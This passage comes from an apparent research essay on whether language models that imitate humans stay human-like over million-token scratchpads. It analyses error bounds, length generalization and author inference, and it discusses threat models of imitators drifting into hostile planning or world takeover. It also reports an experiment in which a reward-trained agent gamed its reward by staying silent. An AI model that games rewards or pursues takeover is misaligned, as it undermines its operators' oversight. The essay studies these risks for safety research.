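It is also unclear what a person would make of the imitator's situation. Someone who has spent five months on a problem has also eaten, slept and talked to friends, and the imitator's scratchpad may show that it has done none of these things. Cohen accepted that if real people would start to suspect that they were running on a computer, an accurate imitator would too. Wei Dai later asked whether an imitator that realised its childhood memories were made up could panic or go crazy, as a person might. If so, a perfect imitator might panic because a person would. Carlsmith similarly says in his talk that a human in an AI's situation would not be in a normal situation.

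Cohen still did not expect a catastrophe. If the recorded people were well adjusted, he doubted that everyone would end up dead, however strange things became for the imitator. He suggested asking what the real people would do if somebody called them in at that point, and whether they would try to take over the world. Most people surely wouldn't. But a well-rested person who walks in at token 900,000 is like the newcomer with the 5,000 pages, and that person's good sense tells us little about the good sense of whoever wrote them.

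He also thought that operators could keep imitators in check, because they control everything an imitator observes, can reward it using almost no resources, and face only human-level intelligence. He compared the task to maintaining order over a large number of people, which he regarded as historically solvable. Wei Dai had not seen a very robust solution to that problem, and worried that holding so much power could corrupt the operators' own values.

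A more modest defence is that an imitator may not be perfectly safe, but it should be at least as safe as the people it imitates, who are already working on dangerous problems. This seems fair when the imitator does what people do, but less convincing when it does something no person has done.

Edouard Harris gave an extreme example in the discussion under Evan Hubinger's *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021). Suppose we copy the brain of Bob, a smart man we trust, into software and run it a million times faster than normal. In one year, the copy has a million years to work out how to protect the world from dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's main objection was that imperfect copies of Bob would kill us if they did that much work. He added that sufficiently complicated uses would eventually break even a faithful copy, because they would break the real Bob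 too.

Wei Dai himself suggests keeping an emulated human in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, with other emulated humans for company, so that nothing strains their values too much. An imitator's operator could try something similar by keeping each piece of work to a length that people are used to. That would make premise 1 much easier to believe, but the operator would have to give up the million tokens of unbroken reasoning.

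## Whether small errors at each step stay small over the whole scratchpad

Real imitators are slightly wrong at every token, and the case of the author who never gives up showed that small errors can completely change a long scratchpad. Anyone who infers that a whole scratchpad is human-like because each step is accurate therefore has to say how small the errors must be and how to check that they are.

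### How errors add up

The standard measure of error here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one token, it is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the person's probability to the imitator's, averaged over the tokens the person might write next, with each token weighted by the person's probability of writing it. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree. If a person is equally likely to write "so" or "but", and the imitator gives them 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. Cohen and colleagues interpret the divergence as how much evidence the text gives, on average, about which of the two produced it, to a reader who knows both sets of probabilities.

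Next-token probabilities multiply, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. So the divergences of the individual tokens simply add up, a rule that mathematicians call the chain rule:

KL(whole scratchpad) = KL(token 1) + KL(token 2) + … + KL(token T).

Each term on the right is an average over everything the person might have written up to that point. If the terms average ε or less, the total is at most εT.

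Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns this total into a statement about events. Let A be anything that a complete scratchpad either does or doesn't do, such as reach a correct proof or contain a plan to deceive its reader. If p(A) is the probability that the person's scratchpad does it, and q(A) the probability that the imitator's does, then

|p(A) − q(A)| ≤ √(εT/2).

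Suppose, purely for illustration, that ε is one in a million. This would be a remarkably good imitator. Where a person is equally likely to write either of two words, it could put the chances at 50.07% and 49.93%, but not much further off than that. At 10,000 tokens the total divergence is 0.01, and no event can differ in probability by more than 0.07. At a million tokens the total is 1 and the limit is 0.71. At two million the limit reaches 1, and since no two probabilities can differ by more than 1, the inequality guarantees nothing from there on. (A different inequality still gives a limit of 0.93 at that length, which is hardly more reassuring.)

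### Why a small gap doesn't rule out a catastrophe

Even the gap of 0.07 at 10,000 tokens cannot rule out rare catastrophes, because it limits the difference between two probabilities but not their ratio. If one human scratchpad in a billion would contain a serious plan to seize power, Pinsker's inequality still allows the imitator to write such a plan 7% of the time, which is 70 million times as often as a person.

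For things that people essentially never do, a more exact calculation lowers the ceiling on the imitator's chance of doing them to 1 − e^(−εT), where ε is the divergence per token and T is the number of tokens. At a divergence of one in a million per token, the ceiling is 1% at 10,000 tokens and 63% at a million. An imitator can reach this ceiling if it copies a person perfectly, except that before each token it has a one-in-a-million chance of starting on something no person would write. Human text never contains the strange part, so when a developer scores this imitator on human text, the only penalty is that it gives every token a probability 0.0001% too low, which is a divergence of one in a million per token. But if the developer lets it write a million tokens, it will more likely than not start on something no person would write.

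*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the same example. Its model starts out writing like the true source, has a 1/T chance of switching to random words, and never switches back. The paper uses this model to show that its worst-case bound cannot be improved. The arithmetic would be the same if the imitator switched to something competent and hostile instead of harmless random words.

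ε would have to be about 10^(−15) to keep the chance of such a switch below one in a billion over a million tokens, and no test on human text could confirm an error that small.

Part of the trouble is that training penalises an imitator heavily for giving too little probability to what people write, but barely at all for giving a little probability to what they never write. Cohen and colleagues point out that the divergence training controls, which is averaged over the person's text, can be small even when the divergence in the other direction, averaged over the imitator's text, is infinite. This happens if the imitator occasionally does something its human would never do. Training can't easily correct this, because measuring the second divergence requires knowing how likely a person would have been to write the imitator's text.

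Cohen and colleagues also consider safeguarding a reward-trained agent by limiting the gap in event probabilities directly, and conclude that this would work much worse than limiting the divergence. They say the safeguard based on probabilities would fail even if the agent had a perfect copy of a trusted person to stay close to. An agent allowed a gap of 0.07 could raise the probability of the one outcome its designers feared by the full 0.07. A pure imitator has no reason to look for such an outcome, so its errors are probably spread over many harmless oddities. This is an advantage of imitators, but it depends on a view about what kinds of errors they make and doesn't follow from the size of ε.

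### The terms that have no data

The calculation so far used one value of ε for the whole scratchpad. Splitting the sum at L, the length of the longest human demonstration, shows how much this takes for granted:

total divergence = (terms for tokens 1 to L) + (terms for tokens L + 1 to T).

A developer can estimate the terms up to L by keeping some human texts out of training and scoring the imitator on them. The imitator's average loss on those texts is ε plus the person's own unpredictability, which no model can remove. Nobody knows exactly how unpredictable people are, so the loss gives only a ceiling for ε. If another model predicts the same texts better, the difference between the two losses gives a floor for the weaker model's ε.

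Published figures suggest that ordinary models are far from one in a million. Braverman and colleagues report several models' perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. On one collection of news text, an older type of network scored 29.8 and a transformer 28.1. The difference in loss is 0.059 per word, so Pinsker's inequality guarantees nothing about the weaker model's writing after 34 words. Today's models predict text far better than either, but that difference is almost 60,000 times the illustrative ε.

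The terms after L are averages over what a person would have written if they had continued past L tokens. These terms still have true values on the counterfactual reading of "human-like", but a developer has no data to estimate them from, and the model was not trained to make them small. Using εT for the whole scratchpad assumes that the error rate measured before L also holds after it.

Suppose that L is 100,000 tokens and that ε is one in a million up to that point, so the first part of the sum is 0.1. If the divergence per token then rises to one in ten thousand, the total reaches 2 after another 19,000 tokens, and there is no longer any guarantee. No test on human text would have detected this rise. The estimates also get steadily worse long before L, because fewer and fewer demonstrations are that long. The term for token L may rest on a single text.

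People sometimes confuse this gap with the more familiar problem of exposure bias. Once an imitator is reading its own text, one mistake can put it in a situation its training data don't cover, where it is likely to make another. This can happen at token 50, far below L.

The chain rule already accounts for exposure bias. Its terms average over text that a person wrote, but their sum limits the difference between complete scratchpads, including whatever the imitator writes after a slip. A slip can at worst ruin everything that follows, and if the sum is small, ruinous slips are rare.

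The length problem can occur without exposure bias. Suppose a person has typed 900,000 tokens of careful reasoning and a developer uses the imitator to predict the next token. Exposure bias can't arise because the text contains none of the imitator's mistakes, but training never scored a prediction at that length, so the developer has no particular reason to trust this one. A developer can reduce exposure bias by making the imitator more accurate on the texts it already has. The direct remedy for the terms after L is longer demonstrations.

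### What theory guarantees about long runs

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, gave the classic analysis of exposure bias. They considered a learner that copies an expert's actions over T steps, where each step can cost at most 1. If the learner picks the wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The learner has about an ε chance of slipping at each of T steps, and one slip can spoil up to T steps. (This ε counts wrong actions and isn't a KL divergence, but it plays the same part.)

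*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) notes that the quadratic growth can actually occur. For example, a learner might only have to repeat the previous symbol, but flip it by mistake 0.1% of the time. If it is always given the correct previous symbol, it makes one mistake in 1,000 steps on average. If it reads its own output instead, a flip makes the symbols that follow wrong until another flip corrects them. A formula the paper quotes for this sort of problem then gives an average of 284 mistakes over the same 1,000 steps.

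Reasoning need not be so fragile, because people who get a sign wrong on page 3 often notice on page 5 and go back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell show that the extra error grows only in proportion to T if the expert could recover from any slip within a few steps and the learner is also accurate in the situations its own actions lead to. Their method, DAgger, trains for this accuracy by having the expert supply the right action in those situations. An imitator could learn how to recover by training on notebooks and think-aloud records, where people make mistakes and correct them, but it would learn much less about this from published proofs.

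Neither version of the bound helps with the terms after L. Ross and Bagnell's ε is an average over all T steps of the expert's own runs, so a developer can measure it only with an expert who has worked for T steps. The bound limits the damage from errors that someone has already shown to be small at every step.

A later result looks much better for imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the harm from imperfect copying need not grow with length at all. Their learner minimises the same logarithmic loss that language models do. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the whole run receives a single score between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's expected score then falls short of the expert's by no more than

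8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies the learner is choosing among. T doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert ever differ during a whole run, rather than at a single step. For an expert of this kind, that probability is the same whether one measures it on the expert's runs or the learner's, so moving from text the expert wrote to text the learner wrote adds no extra error.

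This is consistent with the chain rule, under which the total grows with T if ε stays fixed. Here the error per step, ε, shrinks about as fast as the number of steps grows. A longer demonstration contains more predictions to learn from, and a network that uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does, can learn from all of them.

All of this requires n complete demonstrations of length T, but there are none in the case this report considers, where T is greater than L.

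Suppose a developer tried to meet the guarantee's conditions and wanted to come within 0.01 of the expert's score, with R equal to 1 and 99% confidence. Suppose also that 1,000 bits are enough to pick the right policy out of the candidates, though a human mind would need far more. The formula then requires about 560,000 demonstrations. At MIRI's original rate, a million-token record would cost $50,000, so the full set would cost $28 billion. The formula is a worst-case bound, so far fewer demonstrations might be enough in practice. But a developer who used fewer would again be relying on experience instead of the guarantee, and nobody has experience with records that long.

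People also don't always act the same way in the same situation. For experts whose actions vary, Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result, where halving the error generally takes four times as many demonstrations rather than twice as many. T still doesn't appear in the bound if each run gets one overall score, such as whether the scratchpad led to a catastrophe. If harm can build up at every token, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of T.

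Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training imitators on runs of different lengths. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, with runs of 50 to 500 steps, the imitators' errors stayed about the same or fell as the runs got longer. In the language task, a small transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. Here, though, imitators did worse on longer series when the number of demonstrations was held fixed. Foster and colleagues attributed this to the task itself, because a longer series needs a more complicated policy, and a measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length.

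Long reasoning probably resembles the brackets more than the walker. Someone five months into a problem has to remember which of many unfinished lines of thought to return to, and in what order, while the walker only has to keep walking. But even in the bracket experiment, Foster and colleagues trained each imitator on demonstrations of the same length as its test.

The theorem also requires that some setting of the network's parameters reproduce the person exactly, which is doubtful for a transformer imitating a human brain. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when no setting does, and found that length matters again. The network may be able to represent a very good copy, but next-token training can produce a different one whose error is larger by a factor proportional to T. If the best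 available copy had a squared error of one in a million, the trained copy could be about as wrong as possible at a million tokens, up to a constant factor.

Rohatgi and colleagues show that the demonstrations contain enough information to find an imitator whose error doesn't grow with length. A known statistical method would find it, but is impractical to run. No training objective that adds up a separate score for each token can avoid the growth in general. Under a standard assumption from cryptography, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do very much better, even for a simplified class of language models. Their data are complete samples of length T.

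If the demonstrator is available during the run, an imitator can have a guarantee without long demonstrations in advance. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) shows that the total divergence of an imitator that can call on its demonstrator grows no faster than T^(2/3) over T steps, measured in the direction that ordinary training leaves uncontrolled.

### How real models drift

The worst cases in these theorems are artificial, so researchers have tested whether ordinary language models behave like them. The tests use entropy, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next word. If an imitator had exactly the right probabilities, its average entropy when continuing its own text would equal the true unpredictability of human text, and would match its loss on human text at every position.

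Braverman and colleagues had GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, write more than 500 continuations of human text, drawing each word from its full set of probabilities. The model's perplexity on human text was 23.7, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 24 equally likely words. By the 700th word of its own text, its perplexity had risen to 61.2. Perplexity also rose in three other models, with the smallest rise from 28.1 to 34.7 and the largest from 58.3 to 93.1.

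The samples show what this looks like on the page. In one, a transformer continued a press release about a company called Bluepoint Games. Within a paragraph, the company had turned into BlueKai, then BluetoothQ Interactive, then BlueMountain, and had moved from Vancouver to California. Each name is a plausible thing to write after the one before. (Braverman and colleagues chose openings that had led to unusually long outputs, in order to show the failure clearly.)

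*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) found that entropy kept climbing as models wrote, across four families of models with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem and wrote up to 1,024 more, with 5,000 examples for each combination of model and data set. On human text, the models' loss stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, so people's writing doesn't get less predictable as it goes on.

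Cao and colleagues then measured the gap between entropy and loss for models of different sizes. For prose, the gap shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger had a gap only about 11% smaller. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size cut the gap in half. On prose, the gap shrank faster with size in the newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 (an exponent of about −0.13), than in the older ones (roughly zero). They suspect that developers of the newer models finish training on cleaner and less varied text, but most of these developers haven't published the details.

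If data and model size grow together, an exponent of −0.10 would mean that cutting the gap by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as much data. With the newer families' exponent of −0.13, it would take about 50 million times as much. Neither increase is a realistic way to get an imitator that stays stable for a million tokens.

Cao and colleagues offer an explanation based on rare words. Suppose a model goes off track whenever it writes a word it saw only once in training, because it never learned what comes next. More data makes some of these words familiar but also adds new words that appear only once. In ordinary prose the supply of rare words hardly runs out, so the risk per token falls very slowly. Code has a smaller stock of rare words, and the same calculation predicts an exponent of −0.33, close to the measured one. If the same holds for rare ideas, as Cao and colleagues suggest,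 then an imitator working on an unsolved problem is at high risk of going off track, since it should be producing rare ideas all the time.

This may surprise people who use chatbots, which write long and coherent answers. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, lowers entropy. In the largest models it lowered entropy so far that the gap reversed, and their next-word predictions became overconfident. Sampling unlikely words less often also reduces the drift. Both remedies make the output steadier, but they raised the models' loss on human text. This means the models became worse at predicting what people write, which the safety argument relies on them doing well.

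Cao and colleagues prove that this trade-off can be avoided. A developer could remove the drift without increasing loss by lowering the probability of each word according to how much uncertainty it would lead to later. The full procedure requires a separate predictor for every position and every candidate word, so nobody can use it as it stands. Braverman and colleagues tried a version that takes little compute and looks only one word ahead. It lowered one small model's perplexity on its own text by almost 20 points.

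All of these experiments stop at around a thousand tokens, well within the length of the documents the models trained on, so they show exposure bias only where human data are plentiful. They don't measure the terms after L, and the curves can't simply be extended to a million tokens, because the drift might level off or speed up.

### What entropy leaves out

If an imitator's entropy drifts away from its loss on human text, its complete texts can't have the same distribution as people's. But a match is only weak evidence that the distributions are the same, because entropy is an average. A model that was too repetitive on half its pages and too erratic on the other half could still have an average entropy that matched its loss.

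Rising entropy is also probably one of the safer ways for an imitator to fail, because a system that can't keep a company's name consistent for a paragraph will struggle to carry out a plan against anyone. The remedies that make its text coherent remove this accidental protection without making its aims any more human.

Entropy reveals almost nothing about motives. An honest researcher and a fraud can write equally predictable sentences, and a plan to mislead one's supervisors needs no unusual words. An imitator could therefore have exactly the right entropy at every position and still have goals that would appall the people it copies. Averages over 5,000 samples would not reveal sufficiently rare behaviour either. If an imitator turns on its operators once in 100,000 scratchpads, there is a 95% chance that 5,000 samples include no example.

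## What an imitator does at lengths absent from its training data

Two predictors can give identical probabilities for every text up to L tokens but differ past L, where one continues as a person would and the other writes the word "the" forever. If no human text in training is longer than L, both get the same training score, and more texts of the same lengths wouldn't separate them. If training produces the first predictor, that is because of the learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to arrive at some predictors rather than others that fit the data equally well. This bias comes from the network's design, its random starting values, and the way the training algorithm adjusts them.

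Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that if we know only that a model was trained to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because it could do anything on unfamiliar inputs. We need some account of what kind of predictor training tends to produce.

Real networks do differ from one another at lengths absent from their training data. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) trained five networks on worked solutions to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods. The training puzzles had up to eight disks. Four networks solved every eight-disk puzzle but almost none of the larger ones. The fifth, Mamba, solved 49% of puzzles with twelve disks. The results also depended on each network's random starting values, so Malach and colleagues trained each network several times and reported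 its best attempt.

### What changes as a text gets longer

A network needs some way to represent each token's position, and training on texts of at most L tokens doesn't tune it for positions beyond L. *Position as Probability* (Lee, 2025) surveys attempts to fix this. On several simple tasks, removing position information altogether worked better on long inputs than the standard ways of supplying it, but accuracy still fell off quickly.

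Longer reasoning also tends to have more parts that depend on one another, so a step in the fifth month may rely on a lemma from the first week and an exception to that lemma from the third week.

People also write some things only after working on a problem for a long time. They discover that two months of work rest on a mistake, start again for the fourth time, or get sick of the problem.

Long books provide training data at late positions but contain very little of the long reasoning an imitator has to reproduce. *War and Peace* runs to about 750,000 tokens in English, so a developer with a large enough context window could train an imitator on token 700,000 of a human text. But a reader can usually predict Tolstoy's next sentence fairly well from the last few chapters, and the published novel leaves out his abandoned drafts. An imitator trained on novels might write fluent prose at token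 700,000 of a scratchpad without having seen an example of what people do with five months of half-finished reasoning. A developer who checks only how well it predicts the ends of long books could easily miss this.

### Tasks where short examples are enough

Length generalization means performing correctly on sequences longer than any seen in training. Malach and colleagues define it for tasks that have problems of every size n and one correct answer to each problem. A learning method achieves it if, for any error rate above zero, there is a size n₀ such that training on problems up to n₀ almost always produces a model whose error stays below that rate at every larger size.

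For years, imitators failed on problems longer than those in their training data. Lee lists an earlier transformer that added seven-digit numbers perfectly but got every eight-digit sum wrong. Lee's own transformer learns how to measure the distance between tokens. After training on ten-digit numbers, it could add and multiply numbers of more than 30 digits. Lee counted an answer as correct only if all the intermediate steps were right.

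Malach and colleagues got much further with state-space models such as Mamba, which keep a fixed amount of memory instead of looking back over the whole text. They gave their models a tool for looking things up in the earlier text. In the arithmetic tasks, the tool moved pointers along the text and read the token under each one.

| Task | Model | Largest size in training | Size in test | Correct |
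|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | Mamba | 5 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | Mamba | 10 digits | 1,000 digits | 100% |
| Multiplying by a one-digit number | Pythia, a transformer | 10 digits | 20 digits | 79% |
| Evaluating a logic circuit | Mamba | 10 nodes | 1,000 nodes | 98% |
| Tower of Hanoi | Mamba | 8 disks | 12 disks | 49% |

(The Tower of Hanoi result is better than it looks. Twelve disks take at least 4,095 moves and eight take 255, so the solutions are 16 times as long.)

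The addition result comes closest to direct evidence for premise 3. Malach and colleagues counted a sum as correct only if the model's written working matched the demonstrated procedure exactly. So an imitator can match its demonstrator over a whole scratchpad on problems 200 times the size of those it trained on. However, the demonstrator was a simple algorithm. A transformer trained on the same demonstrations failed on longer sums, and Mamba hardly generalized without the tool.

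Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game*, looked for a method that would work for transformers on many tasks. They used computer programs to generate worked solutions in the style of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads one symbol at a time from a tape, looks up what to do in a finite table, writes a symbol and moves on. Each loop was written out as one long sequence of steps, with a single small operation per step. Each step began by copying out the values it needed, so the model never had to search the earlier text and calculate at the same time.

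The recipe was tested on 18 tasks from eight classes of algorithm, using the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. After training only on short addition problems, the model got 97.0% of short sums right, 92.5% of medium ones and 86.5% of long ones. The best earlier method got 35.0% of the long ones right. On one harder task, the full recipe scored 62% at the longest lengths, and leaving out any one of its three parts cut the score to between 11% and 31%.

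Hua and colleagues credit the Turing-machine structure for these results. Wrapping the same steps in human-sounding prose made very little difference. When they trained the same model on an equal number of correct solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which tries one approach after another much as a person does, it was less accurate and generalized less well. This gives some reason to doubt that human-like reasoning will hold up at great length, because the structure that did hold up was the least human-like part. It doesn't show that human habits of thought break down, since the comparison with prose tested only the wording.

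On most tasks where the model still had room to improve, replacing a fifth of the short examples with longer ones brought it close to its best long-range performance. Longer examples are easy to produce when a program can demonstrate the task, but nobody has them for human reasoning.

### Whether human reasoning follows one rule at every length

Addition generalizes to longer numbers because the same rule produces every digit of the sum, whether the third or the thousandth, from two digits and a carry. Malach and colleagues use the same idea to prove that a state-space model with a memory tool can achieve length generalization on any task a computer can solve, if its training data record the steps of a Turing machine solving it. The machine follows a finite table of rules. Once the training problems are large enough, nearly every entry in the table appears in them, and a longer run only uses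 the same entries more often.

"Reason as a person does" is partly a rule that stays the same at any length. People check the last step, try a small example and ask themselves whether they are making progress, and they do these things in much the same way in the fifth month of a project as in the first week. If what people wrote next depended only on the last few pages and on habits like these, a few days of records might well cover nearly everything an imitator would need to learn.

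But it also depends on everything the person has come to believe about the problem, and on how long they have been working on it. Short records can't cover all these combinations. People also learn as they work, which is a separate difficulty for an imitator. The formal definition requires only that *some* training length, n₀, be enough. For addition, n₀ can be as low as five digits, but for human reasoning it might be a year, when the records cover only a few days.

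Hua and colleagues accept that their recipe doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which has no algorithm whose steps a program could print. Even among tasks that do have algorithms, training on one task did little to improve performance on others of the same class. If skill at one kind of long calculation transfers so poorly to a closely related one, it seems optimistic to expect good habits in short essays to carry over to a million tokens of research.

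In an experiment a little closer to ordinary work, Malach and colleagues had a language-model agent fix a bug in programs of 4 to 16 files and collected around 100,000 records of its attempts. They trained a transformer and a Mamba model of the same size to imitate the successful attempts, then let both write past their 8,192-token training length on larger programs. The transformer fixed over 90% of the small programs, more than Mamba did, but Mamba held up much better on large ones. So an imitator can work somewhat past its training length even when the demonstrator is not following a fixed procedure.

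The bug was always the same, though. A variable had to be passed through a chain of files, and the agent's instructions explained how to fix it. The researchers measured whether the copy succeeded, not whether it behaved like the agent. The agent did worse as programs got larger, so a faithful copy should have done worse too. The researchers had also discarded the agent's failures before training the copy. A copy that succeeds where the agent would have failed is useful, but premise 3 is about whether the copy matches the agent.

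### The argument from simplicity

If several predictors fit the training data equally well, a preference for simple explanations might determine which one the network learns. Cohen and colleagues mention Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalize well because training roughly favours short programs. The dispute is then over whether a predictor that imitates a person at every length is simpler than the alternatives.

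David Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, feared that imitating humans might not be safe. A flexible model that learns to copy human decisions should learn something like the process behind them, including planning, but it probably won't recover that process exactly. A person may plan only so far ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model could learn to plan without learning these limits. In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Krueger added that he was worried about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler than human planning by most measures. He was quite unsure how much this mattered, and noted that the mistakes might be harmless and that developers could choose a type of model that doesn't lend itself to planning.

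Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument in which the imitator notices that some human actions look optimal and therefore acts optimally in similar situations. They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data at once. A model that behaves like a person in most contexts, but plans optimally for goals X, Y and Z in contexts A, B and C, would be "curiously cumbersome". It would also fit the data badly, since no person has ever planned optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to be sure of a result. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from such a planner. If a small change to a model would make it fit better, they expect an advanced learner to find the change.

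This reply covers only some of what could happen past L. A model could also act like a person for the first L tokens and then like an optimal planner. Such a model is more complex than a model of the person alone, because it has to represent the person, the planner and a rule for when to switch. A learner that prefers simplicity should choose the model of the person alone. But both models fit the data equally well, so the argument about fit no longer helps. The result depends on how strongly the learner prefers simplicity and on what counts as simple for a neural network, which nobody can yet measure very well.

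The reply fails when the human limit adds the complexity, as with the author who never gives up. If no record lasts five months, "keeps working on the problem" fits the records as well as "keeps working on the problem, but gives up after about five months". The first description is also shorter because it doesn't need a change in behavior at five months, so simplicity supports Krueger's argument in this case.

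Krueger's example, a planner that looks too far ahead, is probably easier to catch, because people who expect to spend 30 years on a project begin differently from people who have a week. But an imitator might also fail to learn how strange a line of thought can become before a person asks someone else about it. Without that limit and the tendency to give up, it would lack two of the things that stop people from following a bad idea to the end, though it wouldn't necessarily have a goal of taking over anything.

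### What an ideal learner would still consider possible

The worry that even an ideal predictor can't rule out inhuman actions in an unfamiliar setting rests on a proof by Cohen and colleagues. Their learner considers every explanation of the data that can be written as a computer program. It gives each one a starting weight of 2^−k, where k is the program's length in bits, and then reduces the weight of those that predict badly.

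Every explanation that fits the data has a twin that behaves identically until some event E that has never happened, and differently afterwards. Describing E and the new behaviour adds Δ bits to the twin's program, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E changes the ratio between their weights.

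A long scratchpad will contain many unprecedented events, including some that are very easy to describe, such as "the text has passed a million tokens." Cohen and colleagues prove that, as experience accumulates, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so simple unprecedented events run out extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions however much driving their developers record.

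Suppose one twin, which becomes a ruthless planner after E, takes 200 extra bits to specify. A reward-trained agent that must stay close to the imitator could copy this twin with a total KL divergence of about 139 nats, or only 0.00014 nats per token over a million tokens. Sampling directly from the imitator has about a 1 in 10^60 chance of producing the twin's behaviour, and Cohen and colleagues agree that such behaviour is fairly unlikely in that case.

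However, there are many twins, and those that do something simple, like repeating a phrase or outputting nothing, need far fewer than 200 bits. If real networks resemble the ideal learner at all, a pure imitator at unfamiliar lengths should go wrong in simple ways much more often than in elaborate ones. This is mildly reassuring, although Cohen and colleagues argue that all-out pursuit of a goal is also fairly simple to describe.

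They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model that had learned only to predict text. One copy played a student, and an agent built on another copy played a teacher. The agent earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive, but a fixed budget limited how far it could diverge from Mixtral over the conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, which tended to produce an empty reply from the student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

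Much of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, staying silent added little, because Mixtral itself predicted more silence after several empty turns. This part of the result applies to pure imitators too, because once a text has become odd in a simple way, continuing the pattern is a good prediction.

### What length suggests about the author

A good prediction of the next sentence depends on who is writing. Hubinger and colleagues describe an advanced language model as inferring the circumstances that probably produced a text, then using them to predict what comes next. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess, which in 1990 would most likely have been played by two brilliant humans, but by 2022 almost certainly by a computer. A scratchpad's great length could similarly be evidence that a computer wrote it.

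Every complete record in the training data stops by token L, so an accurate imitator should assign more and more probability to the end-of-text marker as a text approaches that length. Without intervention, it would rarely reach a million tokens. An operator can block the marker to keep it going, but the imitator is then predicting an author who has kept writing long after everyone in the records had stopped.

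Some invented numbers show how strong this evidence could be. Suppose people write 1,000 times as many texts as AI systems do, but only one human text in ten million reaches a million unbroken tokens, compared with one AI text in a thousand. Length alone then makes the odds ten to one that an AI wrote a text that long.

The likelier author of such a long scratchpad might also be a committee or a computer program. A committee is still made up of people, but the safety argument would then have to be about groups. A program can print a log forever, and an imitator that continues the text as a log will probably be useless but harmless.

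An AI author is more worrying. Developers have published many scratchpads by reward-trained models, so these models probably wrote most of the very long unbroken reasoning in text collected from the web in 2026. An imitator trained on that text would predict accurately by continuing long reasoning as those models do. But it would no longer be predicting people, so premise 2 would fail along with premise 3.

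Hubinger and colleagues found a small example of this. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, write a short article about the future of AI and then complete a sentence about who wrote it. It named "an AI writer". When the sentence came before the article, it gave the name Sophia. They warn that OpenAI had trained this model further after it learned to predict text, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

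Removing AI text from the training data would help, but they don't think it would solve the problem. A good predictor can assign some probability to the author being a powerful AI without having seen one, much as people can imagine one. That probability rises when the text is something people are unlikely to write. They worry most about a predictor that treats the author as a superintelligence hostile to people. Such a predictor could be dangerous without being superintelligent itself, just as it would be unwise to take advice from a human researcher who was doing their best to act as a hostile superintelligence would.

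They also warn against feeding a model's results back in as the start of another run, because a year's worth of research that appears overnight is less likely to be the work of people than research that took a year. A scratchpad that contains months of work but never mentions time off raises a similar problem, because a human author becomes less plausible as it gets longer.

The imitator might even correctly infer that a model like itself wrote the text. Hubinger and colleagues point out that almost any continuation would then be a correct prediction, because the text being predicted is whatever the model writes next. Its output would no longer have to resemble human writing. They hope that training instead produces a model that treats its own text like any other document and predicts how that document would continue, which they consider plausible but uncertain. They also note that developers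 have a commercial reason to want this, because a model that only predicts itself isn't much use.

Cohen and Hutter extract an argument from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which presents an extreme case of this kind of inference. In the argument, an imitator comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, predicts how such stories continue, and so takes over the world. Branwen offered this as fiction and thought it plausible enough to discuss but not likely.

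One of Cohen and Hutter's two replies is that the explanation "people on Earth wrote this" should outweigh "this is a story about a superintelligence", because the first is true, unless somebody deliberately starts such a story. This works well for the training data but less well for token 900,000 of a scratchpad, because people on Earth didn't write that token and the true explanation involves an AI.

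Their other reply is that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can describe a character doing it, but the text would achieve nothing even if someone connected it to the internet. This holds at any length if the imitator is still predicting a human author. If it is predicting what an AI would write, only its own abilities limit it.

Developers have some ways to keep the inferred author human. They could train only on text from before AI writing became common, or label every training document with its date and source and then give the scratchpad a label that points to a person. Hubinger and colleagues discuss both and see problems with each. Old data leave out recent knowledge, and a model may learn to give a label less weight if the text beneath it looks wrong. Even a label that the imitator treats as certain identifies only the writer and provides no example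 of what that person writes after L.

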